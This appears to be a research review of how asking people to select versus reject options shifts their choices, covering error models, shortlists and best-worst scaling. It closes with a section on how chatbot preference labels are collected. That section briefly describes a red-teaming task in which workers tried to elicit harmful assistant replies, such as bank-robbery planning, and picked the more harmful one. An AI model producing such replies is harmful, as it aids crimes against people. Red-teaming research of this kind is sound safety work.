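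Rejecting may sometimes magnify differences more than selecting does. Meloy and Russo (2004), in *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject*, ran two experiments and found that their results reversed when all the options were bad. People accentuated differences more when the task matched the options, either selecting among good ones or rejecting among bad ones. If so, Wedell was right that people sometimes magnify differences, but wrong that selecting always has this effect. The wording of the question may then affect comparisons of two poor chatbot answers differently from comparisons of two good ones.

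### Where people look

Both hypotheses are about what happens in people's minds as they decide, so researchers have looked for evidence beyond the final answers, such as eye movements. People tend to look longer at the option they go on to choose. Many researchers took this to mean that looking at an option makes it seem more valuable, but in most of those experiments people were choosing what they liked best, so the most valuable option was also the one they had to choose.

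*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020) separated goal relevance from value by changing the question. Thirty-one hungry participants first bid for individual snacks under rules that rewarded honest bids. They then saw pairs of snacks while a device tracked their eyes. In some trials they chose the snack they wanted to eat, and in others the one they wanted to avoid.

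Participants looked longer at the snack that fit the question: the one they valued more when naming the snack they wanted, and the one they valued less when naming the snack to avoid. Under both questions, the longer they looked at a snack, the more likely they were to name it.

People often look last at the item they are about to name, which could produce this result even if the question didn't affect where they looked earlier. Sepulveda and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the last two fixations (pauses of the eyes on an item) in each trial, and the result held. They also found it in a task unrelated to liking, in which another 32 people saw two circles of dots and named the one with more dots or the one with fewer. People looked longer at the fuller circle when asked which had more dots, and at the emptier one when asked which had fewer.

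*Two systems drive attention to rewards* (Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues, 2014) had earlier examined the timing of such shifts. Its 23 participants saw pairs of foods they had previously rated positively. In one block of trials they chose which food to keep, and in the other which to discard. At the end they received the food they had kept in a randomly selected trial.

In both blocks, participants first looked briefly toward the food they preferred, about 400 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. In the discard block, their gaze began to favor the less preferred food at 575 milliseconds, and this bias grew over time. In the keep block, their gaze began to favor the preferred food again after about one second, and this bias also grew. Kovach and colleagues conclude that preference guides attention first and the task guides it later. However, the evidence for the early shift toward the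 preferred food is weaker in the discard block, where it was statistically clear for only 25 milliseconds.

These experiments show that the question changes which *option* people examine, but compatibility requires it to change which *features* of an option they weigh. A photograph of a chocolate bar doesn't show its strengths in one place and its weaknesses in another, so tracking someone's gaze can't reveal whether they are thinking about the taste or the sugar. The results don't clearly favor accentuation either. The link between looking and naming was slightly weaker for the snack to avoid than for the snack to eat, but slightly stronger for the emptier circle than for the fuller one.

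Machin's consumer research paper *Choosing by Selecting or Rejecting* comes closer to testing features. Across three experiments, people who decided by rejecting focused more on the undesirable features of the options they discarded than people who selected did. This fits compatibility, at least for the discarded option.

### What people think about when they reject

Laran and Wilcox (2011), in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives*, offer a third explanation. They propose that people who select think mostly about the option they already lean toward, while people who reject think mostly about the other option, because they are deciding whether to eliminate it. If they find that the other option has appealing features, they may keep it and reject their original favorite. This can happen even when neither option is enriched.

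In the first experiment, 163 students considered two apartments. One cost $850 a month and was far from nightlife, and the other cost $940 and was close to it. Most students asked to select an apartment chose the one near nightlife, but most of those asked to reject an apartment rejected that same one. Other students first unscrambled sentences containing words such as "frugal" and "bargain", to make them think about saving money. Among these students, most of those selecting chose the cheaper apartment, and most of those rejecting turned it down.

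In a second experiment, Laran and Wilcox offered 240 students a chance to win either an iPad or cash. They improved one of the prizes in two of the experiment's three versions. The table shows how many students named the favorite, the option that most of the select group chose.

| Options | Favorite | Selected it | Rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments | Near nightlife | 75.6% | 69.4% | 145.0% |
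| Apartments, after words about saving | Cheaper | 63.9% | 64.0% | 127.9% |
| 16 GB iPad or $300 | iPad | 64.0% | 63.6% | 127.6% |
| 32 GB iPad or $300 | iPad | 89.7% | 68.4% | 158.1% |
| 16 GB iPad or $350 | iPad | 61.1% | 87.9% | 149.0% |

Several of these totals are far above any in Shafir's experiments, and they come from groups of only about 40 students. Accentuation can't easily explain them, because the favorite lost its lead each time students had to reject an option.

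In the first three rows, students named the favorite almost equally often under both questions. The same thing would happen if most of the reject group overlooked the word "reject" and named what they wanted. Laran and Wilcox argue against this explanation because only two students in the iPad experiment changed their answers when given the chance 45 minutes later. This is only partly reassuring, since someone who misread the question once could misread it again.

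The last two rows are better evidence against misreading. Doubling the iPad's memory increased the share of students selecting it by about 26 points but didn't significantly change the share rejecting it. Adding $50 to the cash increased the share rejecting the iPad by 24 points but barely changed the share selecting it. If students had overlooked the word "reject", improving either prize should have changed both columns in much the same way. The results fit the idea that students asked to select were thinking about the iPad and those asked to reject were thinking about the money.

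Laran and Wilcox also asked students in the apartment experiment to list what they had considered. Without the words about saving, students who selected listed an average of 5.1 features related to indulgence, which the apartment near nightlife offered, and 3.0 related to thrift or restraint. Those who rejected listed 3.3 related to indulgence and 4.6 related to thrift or restraint. They also listed fewer positive features than those who selected (5.0 versus 6.4) and about twice as many negative ones (1.9 versus 0.9). Shafir's explanation predicts this difference in positive and negative features, although even the students who rejected listed far more positive features than negative ones. Such lists are imperfect evidence of what caused a decision, because people may recall whatever supports the answer they have given or are about to give.

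In another experiment, with 290 students, Laran and Wilcox added the same drawback to both apartments. Among students asked to select an apartment, learning that neither had a swimming pool reduced the share choosing the one near nightlife from 67% to 38%. Among those asked to reject one, it raised the share keeping that apartment from 36% to 73%. The flaw thus hurt whichever apartment the students were presumably thinking about. A shared drawback less related to indulgence, that tenants considered the apartments outdated, made little difference.

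If the effect depends on thinking about the less preferred option, giving people something else to think about should weaken it. Laran and Wilcox had 274 students memorize a four-digit or nine-digit number while deciding about the apartments. With the short number, 68% of those who selected ended up with the apartment near nightlife, compared with 40% of those who rejected. With the long number, the figures were 53% and 69%. The difference between selecting and rejecting is borderline significant with the long number, but the change between the two conditions is clear.

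The gaze experiments support one part of this explanation, since people who reject look longer at the option they like less. But participants in the snack experiment still usually named the less valued snack when asked which to avoid, so extra attention isn't always enough to keep an option from being rejected. Laran and Wilcox expect it to be enough only when the option has appealing features that people would otherwise neglect, and a familiar snack may have few of those.

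## How mistakes and effort can produce the same pattern

In all the explanations so far, the question changes how people weigh the options or think about them. But a choose-plus-reject total can also differ from 100% when preferences stay the same and people make more mistakes under one question than the other. For example, when asked which answer about stale bread is worse, someone who prefers the long one might lose track of the question and name it.

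### Errors without a change in preference

Ganzach works out the simplest case in an appendix. Suppose that 50 + *x* percent of people prefer option A, and that people who select never make mistakes. People who reject do, which pulls A's support *r* points back toward an even split, to 50 + *x* − *r*. The other 50 − *x* + *r* percent reject A, so A's total is

$$(50 + x) + (50 - x + r) = 100 + r$$

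B's total is 100 − *r*. The more popular option ends up above 100% although nobody's preference has changed.

People make mistakes when selecting too, so a more general formula needs two error rates. Let *p* be the share of people who prefer A. Let *e*ₛ be the share of answers that come out reversed when people select, and *e*ᵣ the share that come out reversed when they reject. The two groups name A at these rates:

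$$\text{select A: } p(1 - e_s) + (1 - p)e_s$$

$$\text{reject A: } (1 - p)(1 - e_r) + p\,e_r$$

Adding them gives

$$1 + (2p - 1)(e_r - e_s)$$

Suppose each group has 400 people, 300 of whom prefer A, and mistakes reverse 5% of answers in the select group and 20% in the reject group. In the select group, 285 of A's supporters and 5 of B's name A as better, which is 72.5% of the group. In the reject group, 80 of B's supporters correctly name A as worse and 60 of A's supporters do so by mistake, which is 35% of the group and brings the sum of the two percentages to 107.5%.

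If the two error rates are equal, the total is exactly 100%, no matter how high they are. The formula has no term for strengths or weaknesses, so it applies to two bland options as well as to an enriched and an impoverished one.

This simple model fits the 2021 replication of Shafir's problems surprisingly well if we assume that nobody made mistakes when selecting and that 24% of answers were reversed when rejecting, a rate chosen to fit the data. The model's predictions for the seven two-option problems compare with the actual results as follows.

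| Problem | Selected enriched option | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 102.1% | 101.8% |
| Vacation | 44.4% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Course | 54.5% | 102.2% | 95.1% |
| Lottery pair 1 | 81.7% | 115.2% | 113.0% |
| Lottery pair 2 | 85.2% | 116.9% | 118.6% |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 103.1% | 103.3% |
| Election | 9.3% | 80.5% | 80.2% |

A single error rate reproduces the results for both the "successful" lotteries and the reversed election. Only the course problem is off by more than about 2 points.

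The 1993 results fit much less well. The course problem would require 20% of rejections to be reversed, but the custody problem would require 68%. The unpopular election candidate's total of 113% would require students to make more mistakes when selecting than when rejecting. Shafir and Cheek's new custody problems are also difficult to explain this way, because most people named the enriched parent under both questions. Reversed answers can produce that result only if more than half of one group gets the question backwards.

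The good fit to the 2021 data can't show that mistakes were responsible, because accentuation predicts nearly the same totals. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking for the mistakes directly.

### Chen's experiments

Chen's 2015 doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Selection Versus Rejection*, reports seven experiments intended to test compatibility against accentuation. The experiments used 30 problems about everyday choices, such as restaurants, doctors and computers, and 26 of the problems came from Wedell's 1997 study. Each problem had an enriched and an impoverished option, and each participant was asked either only to select or only to reject.

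For each problem, Chen averaged the enriched option's support across the two frames, then plotted its support in each frame against that average. If the question makes no difference, both lines have a slope of 1. If people tell the options apart more sharply when selecting, the select line is steeper and the reject line is flatter.

Mistakes flatten a line too, since an error rate of *e* multiplies its slope by 1 − 2*e*. If people never make mistakes when selecting, the share of reversed rejections that would explain a pair of slopes is

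$$e_r = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\text{reject slope}}{\text{select slope}}\right)$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to Chen's six choice experiments, one of which had two versions.

| Experiment | Participants | Select slope | Reject slope | Reversed rejections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain online questionnaire | 250 students | 1.30 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Talking aloud | 40 students | 1.04 | 1.00 | 2% |
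| Task emphasized | 604 online workers | 1.07 | 0.93 | 7% |
| Task emphasized | 601 students | 1.18 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Eye tracking | 48 students | 1.20 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Time limit | 606 online workers | 1.12 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Forced waiting | 600 online workers | 1.11 | 0.89 | 10% |

The slopes differed by more than chance in every experiment except the one with talking aloud. (Each pair should add up to 2, so the figures for that experiment probably contain a small misprint.) Chen also calculated choose-plus-reject totals across these experiments. The enriched option's total averaged 94% in the third of problems where it was least attractive, 98% in the middle third and 104% in the third where it was most attractive. Compatibility predicts totals above 100% in all three.

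The plain questionnaire produced the largest effect. Explaining it would require 23% of rejections to be reversed, which is close to the 24% that fits the 2021 replication. That study also ran online and didn't correct participants who misunderstood.

In the second experiment, students thought aloud in a laboratory while deciding. Their choices showed no effect of the question, but they mentioned negative features more often when rejecting than when selecting, and positive features about equally often in both frames, as compatibility predicts. The recordings also showed, as the online data couldn't, that 12 of the 20 students asked to reject treated the first problem as a request to select until Chen reminded them. None of the students asked to select made the opposite mistake.

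These students explained their reasons, and someone corrected their misunderstandings. Either change could have removed the effect. The experiment was also too small to rule out a difference the size of most that Chen found later, though its margin of error does rule out one as large as the difference in the plain questionnaire.

Chen then rewrote the questionnaire to make the task hard to miss. The words "choose" and "reject" appeared in bold red, and each participant answered 15 problems instead of 30. A practice question offered a certain gain of $60 or a certain loss of $60, and anyone who clicked the wrong one got a warning. At the end, Chen asked participants what their task had been and excluded those who answered incorrectly. The effect shrank in both versions but didn't disappear.

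In the eye-tracking experiment, students again came to the laboratory and got reminders about the task, but they didn't have to talk, and the effect returned. Chen takes this as evidence that the effect had disappeared in the talking experiment because students had to give reasons, and not just because of the reminders.

The written options put each feature on its own line, so Chen could measure whether students looked more at strengths or weaknesses, which isn't possible with photographs of snacks. Chen found no sign that the question changed this balance. This is evidence against a version of compatibility in which people search for weaknesses when rejecting, although they could still give a weakness more weight without looking at it longer. Students also looked back and forth between the options about equally often in both frames, whereas Chen had expected accentuation to produce more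 comparisons when selecting.

The clearest difference was in the average length of eye pauses, which was 217 milliseconds when students were rejecting and 211 when they were selecting. Researchers often treat longer pauses as a sign of greater mental effort. But the difference was only 6 milliseconds, and students spent almost the same total time on the options in both frames.

In the last two experiments, Chen varied the time available. One gave participants a countdown for each problem, which cut the average decision to about 12 seconds, half the usual time. The other hid the button for moving on until the average decision time from an earlier experiment had passed. Neither change detectably altered the size of the effect compared with online workers who had no time constraints. The forced wait also makes simple rushing an unlikely explanation. Chen had discarded about a quarter of the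 answers to the plain questionnaire, mostly because they came too quickly for anyone to have read the options, but almost none from the experiment with the forced wait.

### Is it confusion?

People misunderstood the task much more often when they had to reject. Across the four online experiments with the practice question, an average of 12.7% of those rejecting answered it wrong, compared with 1.2% of those selecting. Careless clicking should affect both groups equally, so it can't explain most of this gap.

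The remaining experiment, in which 300 people rated single options, showed an even larger gap. Its practice question described a lottery with a certain gain of $60. When Chen asked people how likely they were to choose it, 1.9% gave a rating in the wrong half of the scale. When asked how likely they were to reject it, 38.7% did, and a third of the group gave the highest possible rating, as if they had been asked about choosing.

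Chen concludes that confusion contributes to the effect but can't explain all of it. The effect was smaller when the instructions were clearer, but it remained despite the red lettering, the warnings and the exclusion of people who couldn't say what their task had been. Comparing the two versions with emphasized instructions also supports this conclusion, because the students showed a larger effect than the online workers even though fewer of those asked to reject got the practice question wrong (10%, compared with about 16% of the online workers).

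These precautions work better against lasting confusion than against momentary slips. A participant can know that the task is to reject and still click on the favorite by mistake. Such slips would have to occur in 7% to 17% of rejections to explain the effects that remained. That rate seems high for people who had been warned, but Chen's data don't rule it out.

Shafir's original article contains a hint about how such slips might happen. According to Chen, 59% of one group reported rephrasing the reject question as a select question, while 14% reported doing the opposite. Someone who rephrases the reject question can still answer it correctly by working out which option to keep and then naming the other one. But this adds a step, and anyone who forgets that step names the favorite.

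### Is it effort?

Chen proposes that understanding a reject question takes mental capacity that people would otherwise use to compare the options. This would make people less discriminating when they reject, consistent with accentuation. Wedell instead suggests that people feel a greater need to justify a selection. Chen points out that Meloy and Russo measured how certain people were of their decisions and found no greater commitment when selecting. The published version, *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect* (Chen and Proctor, 2017), also attributes the effect to effort rather than motivation.

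The evidence for effort is mixed. Rejecting took about 2.7 seconds longer per problem than selecting in the plain questionnaire, and 2.6 seconds longer among online workers with emphasized instructions. It took no longer among students with the same instructions, although their choices showed a larger effect than the workers'. Rejecting also took longer in the experiments with time constraints, but Chen set separate time limits and waiting times for the two frames, based on how long people had previously taken, and these settings caused part of the difference.

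Time constraints did not change the effect, which is also hard to explain this way. If people discriminate less because they have too little capacity left, halving their time should make them discriminate even less, and making them wait might help them discriminate more. Chen infers that the process is fairly automatic. That may be right, but "effort" is then a less obvious name for the process.

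Another difficulty is that naming the worse option doesn't always produce noisier answers. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked two groups of 30 people to name the best of four consumer products in some blocks of trials and the worst in others. A product that stood out more in value was easier to identify correctly, and this benefit didn't differ detectably between the two tasks. People weren't reliably slower at naming the worst product either. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest difference. Still, people who have practiced with familiar products may not find naming the worst much harder than naming the best, whereas someone reading a paragraph about two unfamiliar doctors may.

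### Telling the causes apart

Misreading "reject" as "select", random slips and less capacity for comparison can all produce the same percentages, but more detailed data should show a different pattern for each.

Questions with obvious answers are the best way to detect misreading. A person too distracted to compare two restaurants carefully can still see that losing $60 is worse than winning it. But someone who is asked to reject an option and thinks the task is to select one will confidently name the gain. Errors caused by limited capacity should therefore occur mostly in close comparisons, while misreading should affect easy and difficult ones alike.

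Repeating a question helps researchers measure random slips. If a person's preference stays fixed and each answer has an independent chance *e* of being reversed, two answers to the same question will disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). An error rate of 5% produces disagreement 9.5% of the time, and an error rate of 20% produces it 32% of the time, so researchers can estimate the error rate without knowing what anyone prefers. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) used a more elaborate version of this approach, a "true-and-error model", with 220 people who judged each problem four times.

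But repeating a question doesn't detect people who misread it every time. Their answers are consistent, so they look like people who firmly prefer the other option. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains that true-and-error models assume errors are independent, and a lasting misunderstanding breaks that assumption. Sepulveda and colleagues excluded participants who consistently chose the snack they preferred when asked which one to avoid. That is sensible in a study of attention, but a study of misreading needs to count those people.

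Chen recommends placing several obvious questions throughout an experiment instead of just one at the start. If people asked to reject got 12.7% of these questions wrong and people asked to select got 1.2% wrong, then by the general formula, misreading would add nearly 6 points to the total of an option that three quarters of people prefer. It would add about 3 points for an option that 64% prefer, compared with the 19-point excess in Shafir's custody problem. Shafir's students may have misread more often than this, because they answered only two or three problems each and the error rate could be much higher on a first question with no warning, as it was for the students who talked aloud.

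## Picking the best or removing the worst from longer lists

Most of the experiments so far used pairs, where naming the worse option also identifies the better one. With three options, a person who picks the best is finished after one answer, but a person who removes the worst must then remove another to arrive at a favorite. The two procedures can favor different options even if the person reads every question correctly and weighs strengths and weaknesses the same way throughout.

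### One set of strengths, two results

Suppose three chatbot answers, A, B and C, have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A reader asked to pick the best answer chooses each one with a probability proportional to its strength. The strengths add up to 7, so the reader picks A 4/7 of the time, or 57.1%.

When the reader removes the worst answer instead, the weakest should be removed most often. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which ranks items by relevance, makes an item's chance of removal inversely proportional to its strength. The reciprocals of the three strengths are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the reader removes A 1/7 of the time, B 2/7 and C 4/7.

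The reader then applies the same rule to the two answers that remain. If C has gone, B goes next with probability 2/3. If B has gone, C goes next with probability 4/5. Either way A is left, so A comes first with probability

$$\frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{5}=\frac{64}{105}$$

or 61.0%. The strengths are the same, yet A wins almost 4 points more often. The table also shows how often each answer comes last if the reader keeps picking or removing until all three have a rank.

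| | First, by picking | First, by removing | Last, by picking | Last, by removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (strength 4) | 57.1% | 61.0% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| Answer B (strength 2) | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Answer C (strength 1) | 14.3% | 10.5% | 61.0% | 57.1% |

If the reader picks the best item, one lucky pick is enough to put C first. If the reader removes the worst item instead, C must remain after two removals to come first, and the first removal gives A an extra chance of finishing last.

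With only two answers, the two rules give the same result. A beats B two thirds of the time whether the reader picks the better answer or removes the worse one, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts if each answer's strength is *e* raised to its score.

In this example, 57.1% of readers pick A and 39.0% discard it in one of the two rounds, so its choose-plus-reject total is about 96%. This means 100% isn't exactly the right baseline for three options, even when the last one left counts as the favorite. But the difference is small, and it makes the excess in Shafir's three-lottery problem, where students also gave up two options one at a time, slightly harder to explain.

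### Rankings that don't reverse

Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, call the two procedures repeated selection and repeated elimination. They cite a 1959 result by the psychologist Duncan Luce that applies when choices follow the strength rule. The two procedures then give the same probabilities for rankings of three or more options only when every ranking is equally likely, which requires all the options to have equal strength. This is true even if elimination uses different strengths from selection.

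Yellott reached the same conclusion in 1980 by thinking about errors. Picking in proportion to strength is equivalent to adding random noise to each option's score and taking the highest, if the noise has a particular lopsided shape, with large errors mostly upward. A reader who picks this way occasionally overrates a weak answer by a lot but seldom underrates a strong one by as much. Under the removal rule, the same noise applies to how bad each answer seems, so large errors mostly make answers look worse than they are. As a result, C comes first more often by picking, and A comes last more often by removing. If the noise were symmetrical, like a bell curve, it wouldn't matter whether the reader picked the best or removed the worst.

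Some models of ranking, such as the Mallows model, give a ranking the same probability whether someone builds it from the top or from the bottom. The Mallows model starts from a reference order and makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the reference. The number of such pairs depends only on the finished ranking.

A reader could also remove answers in a way that always reproduces the results of picking exactly, by using separate odds for every possible group of remaining answers. Fixed strengths would not work, because after removing C, the reader would have to keep A over B 62.5% of the time, although A beats B 66.7% of the time when the two appear alone. Ragain and Ugander's claim that no elimination rule could reproduce such rankings with four or more options is too strong. In their proof, they mistake the probability of a whole ranking for a conditional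 probability.

The documentation for a widely used dataset of people's sushi rankings originally had the order backward. Anyone who fitted a selection model to the reversed rankings was in effect fitting an elimination model. Ragain and Ugander found that an elimination model fits the correctly ordered rankings slightly better than a selection model does. This doesn't establish that people ranked sushi by crossing out what they disliked, since a model can fit the rankings well without describing how people made them.

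### Shortlists

People often want a shortlist rather than a single winner, and can keep as many options as they like. They can make the shortlist by *inclusion*, listing the options worth keeping, or by *exclusion*, crossing out the ones that aren't. Someone who applies the same standard should end up with the same shortlist either way.

In *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (1997), Ilan Yaniv and Yaacov Schul found that people kept more answers when asked to eliminate the unlikely ones than when asked to include the likely ones. Each question in their two experiments had 20 possible answers. People who eliminated kept an average of 9.9 in one experiment and 8.9 in the other, while people who included kept 3.6 and 4.6.

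In the first experiment, the average answer had an 18% chance of inclusion and about a 50% chance of elimination, for a total of roughly 68%. In a forced choice between two options, the two totals always average 100%, so a general shortfall like this can't occur. Compatibility can't explain the shortfall, because it should raise the totals of enriched options.

The longer lists also contained the correct answer more often, but that doesn't necessarily mean elimination made people better judges. A random list of 9.9 answers out of 20 would contain the correct one about half the time, and a random list of 3.6 would contain it 18% of the time. Yaniv and Schul describe the gain in accuracy as a logical consequence of the difference between the procedures.

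They explain the difference with two thresholds. People include an answer if it seems likely enough to pass a high threshold, and eliminate it if it falls below a lower one. An answer between the two is therefore left off the list when people choose what to include, but stays on it when they choose what to eliminate. Based on the averages above, about 6 of the 20 answers in the first experiment fell between the thresholds, and about 4 in the second.

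This account predicts that the procedure matters most for middling options, because both procedures keep the excellent ones and drop the hopeless ones. Yaniv and Schul (2000), in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice*, tested the prediction with realistic career decisions, using options whose strength they had measured beforehand. Lists were again longer under elimination, and the gap between the procedures was largest for middling options. Yaniv and Schul attribute the two thresholds to different starting points. People need a reason to add an option to an empty list under inclusion, or to remove one from a full list under elimination.

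Knowledge seems to narrow the gap between the thresholds, as expected. *Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (2002) reports larger differences between inclusion and exclusion among less knowledgeable people. It also connects this finding to a puzzle in opinion polling, where more people decline to "allow" something than agree to "forbid" it. This can happen because people with no firm view can say no to both questions.

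In an older study of hiring, *Decision bias and personnel selection strategies* (Huber, Neale and Northcraft, 1987), people sent more applicants to interview when they had to name those to reject than when they had to name those to accept. An applicant with an ordinary résumé therefore has a better chance of an interview when the employer chooses whom to reject.

The gap isn't always large. In *Liberal-conservative differences in inclusion-exclusion strategy choice*, Jasper and Ansted (2008) had 76 students narrow down 16 candidates for organ transplants. Students who excluded candidates kept 8.40 on average, and those who included them kept 8.15. But the students chose their own procedure, so different kinds of people may have used each one. They also knew roughly how many organs were available. They kept 6.5 candidates on average when there were 3 to 5 organs and 10.4 when there were 14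 to 16, so the supply probably influenced the length of their lists more than any private standard did.

A longer shortlist doesn't necessarily change the final choice. In *Choosing versus rejecting options at different stages of decision making* (1998), Levin, Jasper and Forbes had people narrow 24 cars or 32 graduate schools to a final choice in three stages. People who excluded options kept more of the ones they were unsure about than people who included options, but the two groups' final choices didn't differ. This makes sense if the extra options are middling ones, which seldom win. The procedure matters more when the shortlist is itself the decision, such as when it determines which applicants get an interview.

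Compatibility may still affect which features people consider as they build a list. The dissertation *Consumer and retailer strategies when choosing from large assortments* reports that people who included options formed smaller lists than people who excluded them, and gave more weight to positive features and less to negative ones. It also reports four experiments in which people were more likely to choose inclusion when there were more options. Inclusion takes less work when narrowing 30 products to 4, because people name 4 products instead of 26.

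Exclusion keeps more people on a list, but it doesn't necessarily treat them more fairly. Hugenberg, Bodenhausen and McLain (2006), in *Framing Discrimination*, compared the two procedures in three studies, one about male and female politicians and two about Black and white basketball players. They separated two ways stereotypes can affect judgment. People may have more trouble telling members of a stereotyped group apart, which makes it harder to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Or they may be able to tell the candidates apart but hold each group to a different standard.

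Both kinds of stereotyping were stronger under exclusion. An employer who switches from inclusion to exclusion might therefore interview more people from every group and still widen the difference between groups. Changing the standard for everyone wouldn't correct the first kind of stereotyping, because the employer would still confuse strong and weak candidates from one group more often than from another.

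### Asking for the best and the worst together

In *best-worst scaling*, a person sees a small set of items, usually four, and names the best and the worst. Jordan Louviere developed the method in 1991 from work that Luce and the psychologist Anthony Marley had done in the 1960s. The "best" item can be the one highest in any quality, such as the angriest of four tweets.

Asking for both the best and the worst item settles the order of most pairs in a short list. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) illustrates this with four items. If A is named best and D worst, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. The two answers settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. For *n* items, they settle 2*n* − 3 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is all three pairs for three items but only 17 of 45 for ten. This is a good reason to keep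 the sets small.

Each item appears in several sets with different companions. The usual score, as *You are an expert annotator* (2024) defines it, is

$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times named best} - \text{times named worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

An item that people name best in five of eight sets and worst in one scores 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

Subtracting the worst count from the best count can hide the pattern that Shafir was looking for. An enriched option that people name best three times and worst three times scores 0, and so does a bland option that nobody names. Compatibility would raise both of the enriched option's counts but might not change its score, so the effect is visible only in the separate counts.

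Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested how reproducible such scores are. They measured how positive or negative people found 3,207 English words and short phrases. For the rating scale, 20 online workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, they arranged the terms into 6,414 sets of four, with each term in eight sets, and ten workers named the most positive and most negative term in each set. Each method used about 64,000 annotations, where an annotation is one rating or one judged set.

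They then split each collection of annotations randomly in half, scored the terms from each half, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation, averaged over 100 splits, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many annotations as ratings needed.

The advantage was much larger for phrases that contain a negation.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
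|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All phrases | 1,586 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

People don't use rating scales consistently. When workers rated the same term a second time, minutes or days later, they gave a different number in 37% of cases. With best-worst scaling, annotators don't have to remember what a 2 meant last time, because they only compare the terms on the screen.

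Equal numbers of annotations don't mean equal work, however, because a best-worst annotation requires someone to read four terms and answer two questions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't try to measure the mental effort involved. Their reliability test also can't detect a bias that all annotators share, since it would appear in both halves of the data. Finally, they compared best-worst scaling with ratings rather than with asking only for the best, so the experiment doesn't show how much asking for the worst helps.

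Combining the two answers into one score assumes that "best" and "worst" are opposite ends of a single scale. Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable*, tested this assumption in two experiments, one on judgments of area and one on preferences among mobile phones. Participants named the best option in a set, the worst option, or both.

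Hawkins and colleagues found that people's preferences for the best option didn't change when they also had to name the worst, and that their preferences for the worst didn't change when they also had to name the best. Options often named best were seldom named worst, both across the group and within individuals. A model of choices and response times with an inverse relationship between the values for best and worst also fit the data well. They conclude that the two answers reflect one underlying dimension.

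This is good evidence that people needn't use a separate set of preferences when asked for the worst, but it is weaker evidence against compatibility. The first experiment couldn't have revealed a compatibility effect because area has no strengths and weaknesses to weigh. Phones do, but Shafir had to construct his options carefully to produce the effect. Hawkins and colleagues contrast their findings with rather different results for accepting and rejecting options, such as deciding whether to buy something. One possible reason, based on the two-threshold account, is that people need a standard for what is good enough when deciding what to buy, but only need to rank the options to name the best and worst.

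The two procedures can produce different rankings even when best and worst are judged on a single scale. The example with strengths 4, 2 and 1 assumes an inverse relationship between best and worst, yet A came first 57.1% of the time by picking and 61.0% by removing.

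## How human labelers are asked, and what the wording does to training data

Chatbot developers have mostly asked labelers to pick the better of two answers. The main exception is a large early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which asked workers to select the better answer in one task and reject the worse one in another.

### The questions developers ask

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks in which workers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with tasks such as writing or planning and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The first round produced about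 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds were almost entirely about helpfulness, so comparisons that asked for the more harmful reply make up about 27% of the full dataset.

The red-teaming question is an unusual example of the reject frame. It asks for the worse reply, but the workers were trying to get harmful replies, and the conversation continued from the one they named. Naming a reply therefore meant they had succeeded, so they may have treated the task more like selecting. The data also can't show the effect of the frame, because workers always judged helpfulness with one question and harmfulness with the other.

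Bai and colleagues advise other developers not to copy the red-teaming design, but for a different reason. Picking the more harmful reply at every turn made the conversations steadily worse, which was useful for exploring bad behavior but probably not for teaching good behavior.

Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) obscured the original question by summarizing the same data as if a worker labels the response "deemed more helpful or harmless". Anyone who read only this summary would assume that every worker had picked the better reply.

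Later projects have generally asked for the better answer. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback for research, told its human labelers to "decide which response is better", and all four possible verdicts used the word "better". In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts on more than 40,000 pairs for the chip company NVIDIA. Labelers could call either response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or say that neither was valid.

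Projects from 2026 use more varied wording, but most still ask for the better answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real posts from a question-and-answer platform, asked people which one they would "prefer to like or endorse". A person might answer these two questions differently, for example by publicly endorsing a thorough reply that they would find too long to receive. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) asked which response was better but also let labelers choose a tie or say both were bad.

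*Alignment Tampering* (2026) used both frames. Its 20 participants each read 50 prompts with four answers per prompt, and picked the best and worst answer to each. Since everyone answered both questions, the results don't show what either question would have produced alone. Only one participant saw each prompt, so the results also don't show how often people would agree on the best or worst answer.

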